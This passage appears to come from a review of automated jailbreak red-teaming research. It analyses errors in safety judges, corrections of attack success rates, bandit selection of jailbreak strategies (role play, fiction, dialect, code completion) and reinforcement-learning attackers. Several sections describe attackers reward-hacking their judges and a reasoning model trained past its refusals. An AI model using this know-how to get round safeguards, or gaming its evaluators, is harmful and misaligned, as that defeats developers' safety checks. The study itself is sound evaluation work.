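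On Gao's sample, the HarmBench classifier would report about 17% more successes than the raters did, and Qwen2.5-7B would report fewer than a fifth as many as the raters. Gao did not tune the instructions for the language models, so the wording of the instructions may explain part of the shortfall. A rubric that works well with one model can work badly with another. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, using the StrongREJECT rubric, gave completely harmless answers an average score of only 0.04. When Davis and colleagues used the same rubric with three other small models, the scores for refusals were off by about 0.3 on average.

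Davis and colleagues propose a judge in which a language model sees only the answer and reconstructs the request it would fulfill. In a series of comparisons, a model then decides whether the reconstruction, a similar decoy or neither matches the original request. The answer counts as a success if the model chooses the reconstruction in most comparisons. This method reduced the range to 12 percentage points for the attack whose success rate had varied by 82 points between judge models. However, it misses some real successes because a harmful answer may contain too little information to reconstruct the request.

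### Outputs of adaptive attacks

Researchers often validate a judge on answers to well-known attacks. For *DoubtProbe* (2026), three experts labeled 50 answers to each type of attack, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.983. An adaptive attacker can produce different kinds of answers, and it keeps those that a judge counts as successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined this situation with four targets and five kinds of attack, including PAIR and Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. People labeled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a balanced subset of 2,746 answers. Their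 accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. For plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time, compared with 90% on Gao's sample.

Every answer in the study had already passed one judge, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that other judges would have classified correctly. These figures therefore show how hard it is to confirm a claimed success with another automated judge. They don't mean that judges guess at random across everything an attacker produces.

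*ATTCK-R* (2026) provides a less selective test, using conversations from its own adaptive attack. Two doctoral students labeled a random sample, of which 279 conversations remained after exclusions. The best of three judges had an F1 score of 86%, and the others scored 66% and 62%. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are real successes with the share of real successes that the judge flags. The best judge's estimated error rates were about 12% for false successes and 15% for missed ones. It did much better than guessing, but the test covered only one kind of attack.

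Repeated attempts make false successes more common, because the judge only has to be wrong once for a request to count as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that if a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each failed answer, 50 attempts give a 39.5% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false successes. The correction multiplies each rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of answers it flagged that raters also considered harmful.

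### Correcting a success rate

Researchers can correct a success rate if they know two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it accepts, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. The observed rate consists of accepted successes and wrongly accepted failures:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

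true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the true success rate is 2%, then in 1,000 attempts the judge accepts 18 of the 20 successes and 98 of the 980 failures. The observed rate is therefore 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.116 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.02.

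Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This ignores successes the judge misses. Precision also depends on how common successes are, so precision measured on one sample can't correct the rate for another with a different share of successes. On a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures, the judge in this example has a precision of 90%, which would reduce 11.6% only to 10.4%. Among the thousand attempts, only 18 of the 116 it counts as successes are real, a precision of 16%.

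*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample with both human labels and the judge's verdicts. At low success rates, small errors in these estimates greatly change the corrected rate. If the judge's specificity is 92% instead of 90%, an observed rate of 11.6% implies a true rate of 4.4%. If it is 88%, the formula gives −0.5%, which is impossible. Estimating specificity to within two points takes about 860 attacks that humans have labeled as failures.

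*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction for judge errors becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as they do for a judge that is close to guessing. It also notes that researchers can reuse a calibration set for another model only if the judge's error rates are the same for that model. The error rates must also refer to the same kind of trial as the success rate. A judge with 99% specificity on single answers has only about 60% specificity on requests with 50 attempts, if its errors are independent.

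A single margin of error can't replace this calculation, because the judge's error depends on the true success rate. *ATTCK-R* converts its judge's error rates into an expected error of about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. With those rates, the error is that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. If every attack failed, the judge would still report a success rate of 12%.

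### Errors that differ by strategy

A judge's error rates may differ between strategies, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. Suppose that a judge often takes harmful answers for harmless ones when they are part of a story:

| Strategy | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 40% | 50% | 95% | 23% |
| Technical terms | 30% | 90% | 90% | 34% |

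Fiction succeeds more often than technical terms, but the judge's scores show the opposite. Correcting both rates with the judge's average sensitivity of 70% and average specificity of 92.5% widens the false gap, giving 25% for fiction and 42% for technical terms. A correction that uses the same error rates for every strategy cannot change their order. Researchers need a separate calibration set for each strategy, which is a lot of work when an attacker has thousands of strategies.

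*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found differences of this kind in practice. An attack that uses a science-fiction scene succeeded in none of 150 cases according to a classifier, but in 56 according to the language model with a rubric. Persuasion had the highest success rate of all eight attacks under the rubric, at 53%, but only 7% under the classifier. Nobody labeled these answers by hand, so the results don't show which judge was right. Gao found that adding a fictional frame to harmful answers misled the language models far more often than the HarmBench classifier, so it would be wrong to conclude that classifiers generally overlook harm in fiction.

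### When the judge supplies the reward

An adaptive attacker learns from the judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes affect both the attacker's choices and its reported success rate. In the example above, a bandit would come to prefer technical terms, although fiction works more often. Training makes the problem worse because the attacker can also learn to write prompts that trigger the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge wrongly rewards one of eight failed prompts, the attacker becomes more likely to write similar prompts.

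Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its reward without doing what its designers intended. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a trained attacker that earned a high score by exploiting a known bias of language models, so the score wasn't meaningful evidence about the defense under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. Across several attacks, human ratings of how harmful the answers were stayed roughly level as the search went on. Judge scores didn't rise consistently either, so this isn't clear evidence that the attacks were learning the judges' mistakes.

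In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia look for false rewards in a system for testing guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In each round, their attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. A scorer chosen to suit the target then rates each result. For conversations about the bank's policies, the scorer was the language model Opus 4.8.

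The first fault arose in tests of a detector for personal data. Each attack had to contain a particular item, such as a given phone number. If the attacker left it out or changed it, the detector could appear to have missed something that wasn't there. The researchers used 800 of the attacker's prompts with known labels to compare several ways of checking for the item. When the item was absent, an earlier language model check still marked it as present in 13.5% of cases. Jev, a model designed to make decisions instead of writing text, did so in 2.5%. The training system already withheld the reward when a direct search failed to find the item.

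The second fault was counting an attack as a success when it had achieved something other than its goal. The researchers collected 274 cases in which Opus had recorded a success but its written explanation suggested that the attack had missed its goal. One researcher reviewed the goal, the success criterion and the answer in each case and confirmed that all 274 were false successes. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81%.

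These 274 cases don't show how common the fault was, because the researchers selected them for their suspicious explanations. Jev may also be too strict. In a broader test, it rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had recorded, and nobody checked how many of those were real. The study compared judges on stored outputs and never trained an attacker with a corrected reward, so it doesn't show whether the correction would change the attacker's success rate or preferred strategies.

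### A separate judge for evaluation

The usual safeguard is to use one judge for the reward and another for the final success rate, as Ziakas and colleagues do. For instance, GPT-4.1 may use a rubric to score the attacker's reward, as in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), while a different model evaluates the results. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) names reward hacking as a risk and checks for it with a separate judge and human raters.

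A second judge catches only the mistakes it doesn't share with the reward judge. Suppose the reward judge accepts 300 answers, of which 100 are real successes. A second judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, whose mistakes are independent of the reward judge's, would accept 90 of the real successes and 20 of the 200 false ones. But if half of the false successes are of a kind that both judges always accept, the second judge would accept 90 real successes, all 100 of those false ones and 10 of the other 100, for a total of 200. Its agreement with the reward judge would look like confirmation, although 110 of those 200 successes would be false.

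Judges make some of the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected answers that every judge but one had misclassified, and tested the remaining judge on them. That judge's accuracy fell from just over 50% to as low as 17%, whereas it would have stayed the same if the judges' mistakes had been independent. For some requests, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict, so a majority vote doesn't solve the problem.

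Training one judge on another's verdicts makes the two more likely to share mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts, and its agreement with Opus rose from 53% to 92%. This increase shows how well Laya learned to imitate Opus, including any false successes in the training data. The researchers didn't test Laya on the 274 known mistakes.

Human labels are a more independent check if the sample comes from what the attacker produces after adapting. The sample should include answers the judge rejected, since accepted answers alone can't show how many successes the judge missed. It also needs enough answers from each strategy to show whether the judge's errors differ between strategies, so researchers have to sample rarely used strategies separately.

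## Experiments in which the attacker chooses from a fixed list of strategies

An attacker that chooses from a fixed list needs a rule for picking its next strategy based on the judge's verdicts. Most such attackers use a bandit algorithm. Different bandit algorithms can respond differently to the same results, so they may settle on different strategies against the same target.

### How a bandit chooses

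For each strategy, a bandit stores the number of attempts so far, n, and the share of those attempts that succeeded, the mean. After each attempt, it updates the numbers only for the strategy it used, because it has no result for the others. If it always picked the strategy with the highest mean, a few unlucky failures could permanently eliminate a good strategy.

The epsilon-greedy rule guards against this by sometimes choosing at random. With probability 1 − ε, it picks the strategy with the highest mean, and otherwise it picks at random from the whole list. If ε is 0.1 and there are ten strategies, the current leader gets 91% of the attempts and each of the others gets 1%, even if some are nearly as good as the leader and others are useless.

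The upper-confidence rule (UCB) picks the strategy with the highest score, which is

mean + c × √(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of attempts with all strategies and c is often √2. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as a strategy collects attempts. Suppose that after 100 attempts, role play has a mean of 0.5 from 60 tries and dialect has a mean of 0.3 from 10 tries. Role play scores 0.89 and dialect scores 1.26, so the rule tries dialect, the weaker-looking option. If dialect keeps succeeding 30% of the time, its score falls below that of role play after another 17 tries.

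Thompson sampling draws a random but plausible success rate for each strategy and picks the strategy with the highest draw. For a strategy with a successes and b failures, the draw usually comes from the distribution Beta(1 + a, 1 + b), which narrows as results accumulate. In the same example, dialect's draw would be higher than role play's about 13% of the time. Epsilon-greedy would pick dialect 1% of the time if the list had ten strategies, and the upper-confidence rule would pick it with certainty.

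### Ten styles against four targets

Ziakas and colleagues built their attacker, Red-Bandit, on Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training. They trained ten add-ons for it, one for each of the attack styles listed by Samvelyan and colleagues, by rewarding prompts that Llama Guard rated unsafe. During the attack, a smaller version of Llama Guard scores the target's answers, and the bandit uses those scores to choose among the add-ons.

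The training reward doesn't measure whether a prompt fits its style or keeps to the request. The paper gives one sample prompt per style, all based on a request for software that makes cars crash. The word play sample contains no obvious play on words. The historical scenario sample asks how an assistant might help an inventor control objects from a distance, and it mentions neither cars nor crashes. A target could answer that prompt harmlessly, and the word list used in the paper's main test would still count the answer as a successful attack.

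That test uses 104 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and allows up to ten attempts at each. Against GPT-4o, the upper-confidence rule succeeded at least once on 93.3% of requests, and epsilon-greedy on 85.6%. With a single attempt per request, epsilon-greedy did better, at 36.6% against 29.8%.

The researchers left out verdicts from GPT-4o because they thought it tended to miss successful attacks. In their example, a model was asked for a plan to steal a car and explained how to research car theft by defining the scope, gathering data and interviewing police officers. GPT-4o rated this answer safe, which seems reasonable, since it contains no plan for a theft. But the high success rates don't depend entirely on the word list. On a second set of requests, the HarmBench classifier found at least one success in 20 attempts for 85% of requests to Llama 2 7B.

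The next table gives the selection shares in percent, with the upper-confidence rule before the slash and epsilon-greedy after it. All four targets are small or superseded models.

| Style | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scenarios | 6.1 / 1.3 | 34.7 / 5.7 | 22.7 / 35.5 | 23.7 / 24.3 |
| Role play | 9.4 / 1.0 | 14.0 / 1.2 | 8.8 / 1.3 | 10.2 / 21.8 |
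| Word play | 10.8 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 1.0 | 11.2 / 0.5 | 10.2 / 1.5 |
| Hypotheticals | 17.2 / 75.7 | 8.7 / 8.7 | 7.1 / 9.5 | 9.4 / 0.7 |
| Uncommon dialects | 5.2 / 1.3 | 10.3 / 71.3 | 11.1 / 45.6 | 8.7 / 0.2 |
| Technical terms | 13.6 / 0.7 | 4.6 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 1.2 | 8.2 / 3.0 |
| Emotional manipulation | 5.5 / 1.0 | 4.6 / 2.4 | 7.1 / 1.0 | 7.8 / 1.2 |
| Slang | 10.4 / 10.4 | 4.3 / 4.5 | 7.6 / 2.7 | 7.3 / 45.8 |
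| Authority manipulation | 16.9 / 3.7 | 6.0 / 1.3 | 7.6 / 1.3 | 7.3 / 1.0 |
| Misspellings | 5.0 / 1.0 | 4.3 / 1.5 | 7.6 / 1.5 | 7.3 / 0.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the only model against which both rules chose the same style most often, which was hypotheticals. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang for 45.8% of its attempts. The upper-confidence rule used historical scenarios most often against GPT-4o, and slang tied for last place.

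### Whether the shares diagnose weaknesses

Ziakas and colleagues present these shares as a way to diagnose which styles each model is most vulnerable to. They describe GPT-4o as most affected by historical scenarios and role play, and GPT-3.5 Turbo as more vulnerable to uncommon dialects and hypotheticals. The first description matches the shares under the upper-confidence rule, but the second matches those under the epsilon-greedy rule. Under the upper-confidence rule alone, historical scenarios have the largest share for all three OpenAI models, so the apparent difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from switching rules.

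Under epsilon-greedy selection, a style's share of attempts mostly measures how long it was in the lead. With ε at 0.1, a style that never leads gets about 1% of attempts, roughly the share most styles got. Slang, historical scenarios and role play together took 92% of the attempts against GPT-4o, so each must have led for part of the run. Slang led for the longest, but perhaps only by a small margin.

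The upper-confidence shares give more information about how styles compare, because late in a long run all the scores are nearly equal, so a style with fewer attempts, and therefore a larger bonus, must have a lower mean. If each run used all 1,040 possible attempts, the formula implies that the success rates of hypotheticals and authority manipulation against Llama-3.1-8B were within one percentage point of each other. Yet epsilon-greedy used hypotheticals about 20 times as often. Against GPT-4o, historical scenarios would have had a success rate about 12 points higher than role play and 19 points higher than slang. These are rough estimates, and the paper doesn't give success rates for individual styles to check them against. It also reports only one set of shares for each rule and target, so readers can't tell how much the favorites would vary between runs.

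Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *RedTWIZ*, comparing three bandit rules with an equal split on the same options and target. They built their attacker for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams defend coding assistants and others attack them. Each option produces a whole conversation. Two options start with harmless questions about coding or security and escalate, two ask the target to complete or translate code, and three are more elaborate attack programs called RedTreez, Red-DAT and MRT-Ferret. Each run split its first 200 conversations equally among the options, and the rule under test allocated the next 200. The shares below come from the second 200, against Llama-3.1-8B. The last column pools the successes from all four runs.

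| Option | Success rate with equal split | Epsilon-greedy share | Upper-confidence share | Thompson share | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions, escalating | 55% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 62% of 39 |
| Security questions, escalating | 79% | 4.5% | 17.5% | 11% | 80% of 95 |
| Code completion | 86% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 60.5% | 87% of 353 |
| Code translation | 93% | 5.5% | 14% | 1% | 87% of 70 |
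| RedTreez | 89% | 5% | 6.5% | 0% | 86% of 51 |
| Red-DAT | 83% | 3.5% | 18% | 13.5% | 81% of 99 |
| MRT-Ferret | 89% | 5% | 13.5% | 14% | 85% of 93 |

All three rules used code completion most, but its pooled success rate is no higher than code translation's and almost the same as that of RedTreez, which Thompson sampling never chose. All three avoided the escalating coding questions, which were clearly the weakest option. In this experiment, how often the rules chose an option was a reliable sign of a poor one, but not of which of several good ones was best. The pooled rates are approximate because adaptive sampling biases them.

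Adaptation also helped little on this target, because a bandit can't gain much when most of its options work equally well. Horal and colleagues report overall success rates of 84 to 85% for the bandits and 78% for the equal split. However, the successes listed for the equal split add up to 164 out of 200, or 82%, which would reduce the advantage to two or three points. The bandits helped much more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the equal split succeeded 29% of the time, epsilon-greedy 57%, the upper-confidence rule 65.5% and Thompson sampling 70.5%.

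The researchers used the upper-confidence rule in the competition because it kept trying a wider range of options. Against three of the five defended assistants in the second tournament, the option it used most wasn't the most successful. Against one of them, it used escalating coding questions in 111 of its 200 conversations and code translation in 69, although the questions succeeded 25% of the time and translation 44%. This mismatch may have arisen because the rule learned from the team's own judges, whereas the published success rates follow the organizers' annotation guidelines. The team's judge for malicious code missed a quarter of the true cases in its test set, and 12% of the cases it flagged were false positives.

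Horal and colleagues also let bandit algorithms choose which of ten types of malicious software to request. Here too, the most requested type depended on the algorithm. Epsilon-greedy requested worms in 24% of its conversations, Thompson sampling requested ransomware in 27%, and the upper-confidence rule requested all ten types about equally. The choice again made little difference to the result, with overall success rates between 85% and 87.5%, compared with 84% for an equal split.

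A bandit can also choose the steps within a conversation. According to Ziakas and colleagues, *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models via Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Context Switching* (Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, ICLR, 2025) uses a bandit that learns which categories of question to use to change the context and gradually weaken the target's safeguards. A category's success rate here may depend on what the attacker has already asked, so it doesn't necessarily measure how well that category would work on its own.

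### What the bandit and the training contribute

Ziakas and colleagues tested the two parts of Red-Bandit separately against Llama-3.1-8B, with one attempt at each of the 104 requests, and used the word list to judge success. The versions without a bandit chose styles at random.

| Version | Success rate | Successful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 38.5% | 40 |
| Bandit only | 50.9% | 53 |
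| Training only | 55.8% | 58 |
| Both | 58.7% | 61 |

With the bandit, the untrained attacker had 13 more successes, but the trained attacker had only three more. Three is too few to show a real improvement, since the 95% intervals overlap, at 46 to 65% for training alone and 49 to 68% for training with the bandit. The bandit also had only 104 results to learn about ten styles, because the attacker made one attempt per request.

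Training accounts for most of the measured gain, even though it did not use the target's answers. A separate experiment tested whether using them would help. The researchers first trained a Llama-3.1-8B attacker on 80,000 example prompts, then continued its training with one of three rewards: whether Llama Guard rated the prompt unsafe, whether it rated the target's answer unsafe, or an equal mix of both. In the test, the attacker made 20 attempts at each of 200 requests, and the HarmBench classifier scored the results.

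| Reward based on | Success against Llama-3.1-8B | Success against Qwen3-8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 56.0% | 82.0% | 24 hours |
| Answers | 46.0% | 76.0% | 42 hours |
| Both | 58.5% | 77.5% | 40 hours |

The reward based only on answers produced the weakest attacker against both targets. A likely reason is that when the target refuses all eight prompts written for a request, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing. A prompt-based reward probably produces mixed results more often, because the attacker only has to write something that sounds unsafe. No experiment tested this explanation. Some of the training data overlapped with the test requests, which may have raised all three sets of results. The difference between the prompt reward and the mixed reward against Llama-3.1-8B comes from only five requests.

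### Choosing among thousands of strategies

An attacker with a list of ten styles can test each one many times. Zymet and colleagues' selector chooses from 13,311 strategies but has only 10,000 attempts per target, so it can't try every strategy even once. It has to predict how well a strategy will work from the results of similar ones.

A language model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together converts each request and each strategy into 768 numbers, and a second program compresses each set to ten. The selector's neural network uses the 20 numbers for a combination to predict its success. When a fictional framing of a fraud request succeeds, the prediction also rises for similar framings of similar requests. When the researchers replaced the language model with BERT, an older model without this training, the selector learned more slowly and reached a lower success rate.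 The selector's random draws are a form of Thompson sampling.

The researchers compared two versions of their selector with the method of *WildTeaming at Scale*, which combines requests and strategies at random. The exploring version used the larger variance setting and the exploiting version used the smaller one. Mixtral-8x7B wrote the prompts and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. The three targets were all open models that have since been superseded. The figures in parentheses are the number of different requests among the successes.

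| Target | Random combinations | Exploring version | Exploiting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Against Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version had about five times as many successes as random combinations but succeeded on only 22% more requests. It averaged more than four successes per request it succeeded on. The exploring version had far fewer successes than the exploiting version but succeeded on more requests.

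The exploiting version's successful requests grew more alike during the run. Against Mistral-7B, their average similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1, rose from 0.15 in the first 500 successes to 0.33 in the last group, while the exploring version's stayed between 0.15 and 0.16. The exploiting version still used about 480 different strategies for every 500 successes. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets' safeguards vary more between kinds of request than between kinds of strategy.

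This makes it hard to tell how much of the higher success rate comes from better strategies, because some of the gain must come from choosing easier requests. Separating the two would require letting the selector choose only the strategy and comparing it with random choice on the same requests. The researchers did have the trained selector choose only strategies on 400 HarmBench requests, trying each request until it succeeded or reached 150 attempts. It succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. But they compared these figures only with published results for other attacks, not with random strategies, which might also do well with 150 attempts.

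The researchers also grouped the successful requests and strategies of the exploring version against Llama-3-70B by meaning. These are the largest groups:

| Requests | Share of successes | Strategies | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 23.6% | Fictional framing | 30.8% |
| Fraud and cybercrime | 18.0% | Role play | 26.7% |
| Medical misinformation | 14.5% | Obscuring the intent | 22.3% |
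| Privacy violations | 7.8% | Claiming a legitimate purpose | 9.3% |

The shares are fractions of successes, so a group can be large because the selector chose it often, because it worked often, or because the original list contained many similar entries. For instance, fictional scenarios are among the main categories in the *WildTeaming at Scale* collection, and random combinations might also have produced many successes with them. The paper doesn't compare the selector with random combinations, so the table doesn't show that the selector came to prefer fiction.

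The example from the mental health group asks how to suppress severe anxiety without medical help, a question a model might answer even if it weren't disguised. The exploiting version, which had the higher success rate, concentrated even more on medical and health topics. It may have found a real weakness in how the targets handle health advice, or an area where Llama Guard 2 is stricter than the targets' developers intended. Human ratings of these answers would help show which.

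Giving the attacker three strategies at once reduced the exploiting version's successes against Llama-3.3-70B from 5,579 to 3,711. Those successes covered more requests, however: 2,725 instead of 1,900. In a smaller comparison on Mistral-7B, replacing Thompson sampling with an upper-confidence rule lowered the final success rate only from about 78% to 75%. The paper doesn't report whether the two rules favored the same requests and strategies.

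### Preferences carried over to other targets

If a selector has learned the weaknesses of one model, it should lose most of its advantage against another. Zymet and colleagues tested this by training selectors against Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then using them for 5,000 attempts on the other model without further learning.

| Tested on | Version | Trained on the other model | Trained on the same model | Random combinations |
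|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Exploring | 31.2% | 36.3% | 25.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Exploiting | 55.5% | 56.7% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploring | 18.4% | 15.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploiting | 25.4% | 45.0% | 8.8% |

Every transferred selector did better than random combinations, so at least part of what the selectors had learned applied to both models. The exploiting version trained on Llama-3-70B was almost as successful against Mistral-7B as the one trained on Mistral-7B. The selector transferred from Mistral-7B to Llama-3-70B lost nearly 20 points, which suggests that Llama-3-70B has weaknesses that training on Mistral-7B doesn't reveal.

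The comparison favors the transferred selectors, because the success rates for selectors trained on the target model include their early attempts, before they had learned anything. This probably explains why a selector trained on Mistral-7B did better against Llama-3-70B than one trained on Llama-3-70B itself. A fairer test would freeze both selectors after training and give them the same number of new attempts. Easier requests may also inflate the transfer results, since a selector could succeed on both models by choosing requests that either would answer.

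Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, avoid this problem by letting the bandit choose only the attack method, not the request. They used 70 fixed methods and 15 open models, including the comparatively recent gpt-oss-120b, and tested the learned preferences on 1,239 new requests. Without any attack method, the targets still gave harmful answers to about 44% of these requests on average, according to a language model judge.

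Preferences often carried over between related models. A bandit trained on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 succeeded on 87% of requests to the 27-billion-parameter version, compared with about 89% for one trained on the larger model. But the method that did best on average across all targets succeeded on only 6% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, while a bandit trained on that model reached 49% by finding other methods. An attacker that learned its preferences from several older models could therefore miss the main weakness of a newer one.

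The preferences depended less on the subject of the requests. When Shukla and colleagues trained the bandit without requests on the subject used for testing, such as finance or health care, average success rates changed by no more than about six percentage points. Bandits that used each request's wording generally did worse than the best bandits that ignored it. The researchers suspect this was because of how they represented the requests numerically.

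The order of requests can also produce a misleading preference. For Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers constructed an order in which a poor method did best on the first few requests. A rule that tried all 70 methods on those requests and kept the most successful one then succeeded on only 5.1% of new requests. Thompson sampling, given the same order, kept learning from later requests and reached 67.2%. The bandits' success rates fell considerably when they had no separate training requests and had to learn during the test.

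## Experiments in which a reward trains the attacker to write its own prompts

A bandit can only choose among strategies that somebody has already listed. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely, can train an attacker to write whole prompts without such a list. The attacker may find a strategy that nobody had named, but it may also end up writing the same kind of prompt for almost every request.

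Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) reported one of the first experiments of this kind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They trained one language model to write questions for a chatbot and rewarded it when a classifier rated the chatbot's reply as offensive. They also subtracted a penalty that grew as the attacker's writing drifted from the original model's. With a weaker penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies more often but repeated itself more. Many of its questions asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

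### Why training narrows an attacker

Many later attackers have the same kind of objective, including DialTree, the attacker in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the drift from the original model, where a larger β means a stronger penalty. If training reached the best possible result, the probability of each prompt x would be proportional to

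P₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β),

where P₀(x) is the probability that the original model would write the prompt and r(x) is its average reward.

Suppose an attacker originally writes fiction half the time and dialect half the time, and that fiction succeeds on 60% of attempts and dialect on 50%. With β at 0.1, the trained attacker would use fiction 73% of the time, and its overall success rate would rise from 55% to 57%. With β at 0.02, it would use fiction 99% of the time and its success rate would rise to 60%, so it would lose nearly all its variety for a small gain.

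The trained attacker's preference also depends on how often the original model used each strategy. If the original model wrote fiction 90% of the time, and fiction succeeded 50% of the time while dialect succeeded 60%, the trained attacker would still use fiction 77% of the time with β at 0.1.

Real training stops short of this ideal result and learns from small samples, which is another reason the attacker's strategies narrow. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same request. If the attacker uses dialect in 1% of its prompts, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance of containing a dialect prompt. The other groups provide no evidence about dialect, even if it works well.

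GRPO also usually divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If four prompts earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, the last one gets an adjustment of +1.73. If they earn 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last one gets practically the same adjustment. So even when nearly all of an attacker's prompts work, tiny differences in the judge's scores can keep narrowing the range of prompts it writes.

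Reinforcement learning makes everything in a failed attempt less likely, including the parts that were fine. DialTree's attacker had to label its private plan and its question to the target in every turn. It learned this format from examples, but during reinforcement learning the share of outputs with a missing part rose from almost zero to over 70%. The researchers suspect that the attacker stopped using the format reliably because the labels appeared in failed conversations, which made up about 60% of the total early on. They solved the problem by exempting the labels from adjustment whenever a conversation scored below average. The exemption doesn't cover strategy, so training still discourages a sound strategy when it fails because of clumsy phrasing.

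### AdvGRPO's rewards

In June 2026, Microsoft researchers described an attacker called AdvGRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The attacker receives a harmful request and instructions describing a strategy, then writes a prompt for the target. In the main attacker experiments, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was both the target and the judge that supplied the rewards.

The judge rates the target's answer from 0 to 10 for relevance to the request (a), harm (c) and detail (d). The attack reward is

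a(c + d)/200.

| Answer | Relevance | Harm | Detail | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the request | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Relevant and detailed, but harmless | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Relevant and harmful, but without detail | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relevant, harmful and detailed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Partial credit gives the attacker something to learn from before it has any complete successes. But an attacker whose prompts always draw detailed, harmless answers earns the same average reward as one that gets a perfect harmful answer half the time and a refusal the other half. For example, a detailed burglary scene with no usable method could earn 0.5. This formula could therefore cause some of the preference for fiction, even if fiction were no better at producing harmful answers.

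A second reward, with half the weight, rates the prompt itself. It multiplies the prompt's faithfulness to the request by the sum of its ratings for coherence and for following the strategy in the instructions. The faithfulness rating keeps the attacker from drifting toward easier requests, and the strategy rating encourages it to stay with the assigned strategy even if another would work better on the target.

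The program also sets this second reward to zero if a prompt contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists. The researchers added this rule because such formatting often meant that the attacker was answering the harmful request itself. The rule also gives the attacker less reason to try disguising a request as code, even if the target is vulnerable to that strategy.

### Success against GPT-4.1 and other models

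The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. They gave the untrained versions the same strategy instructions and used the HarmBench classifier as a separate judge for the final test. Multi-turn conversations could last up to five turns. Each pair of figures in the table shows the success rate before and after training.

| Attacker | AdvBench requests | HarmBench requests |
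|---|---|---|
| 7B, one turn | 15.8% → 72.5% | 29.0% → 69.5% |
| 7B, several turns | 27.5% → 90.0% | 37.0% → 84.5% |
| 9B reasoning model, one turn | 0% → 79.1% | 0.5% → 71.0% |
| 14B, one turn | 23.3% → 79.1% | 33.0% → 79.5% |
| 14B, several turns | 59.1% → 90.0% | 60.0% → 91.0% |

The reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before the prompt, started near zero because it often recognized the task as adversarial and refused. A third reward rated this reasoning for conciseness, commitment to the attack and faithfulness to the request. The model mostly stopped refusing after about ten training steps.

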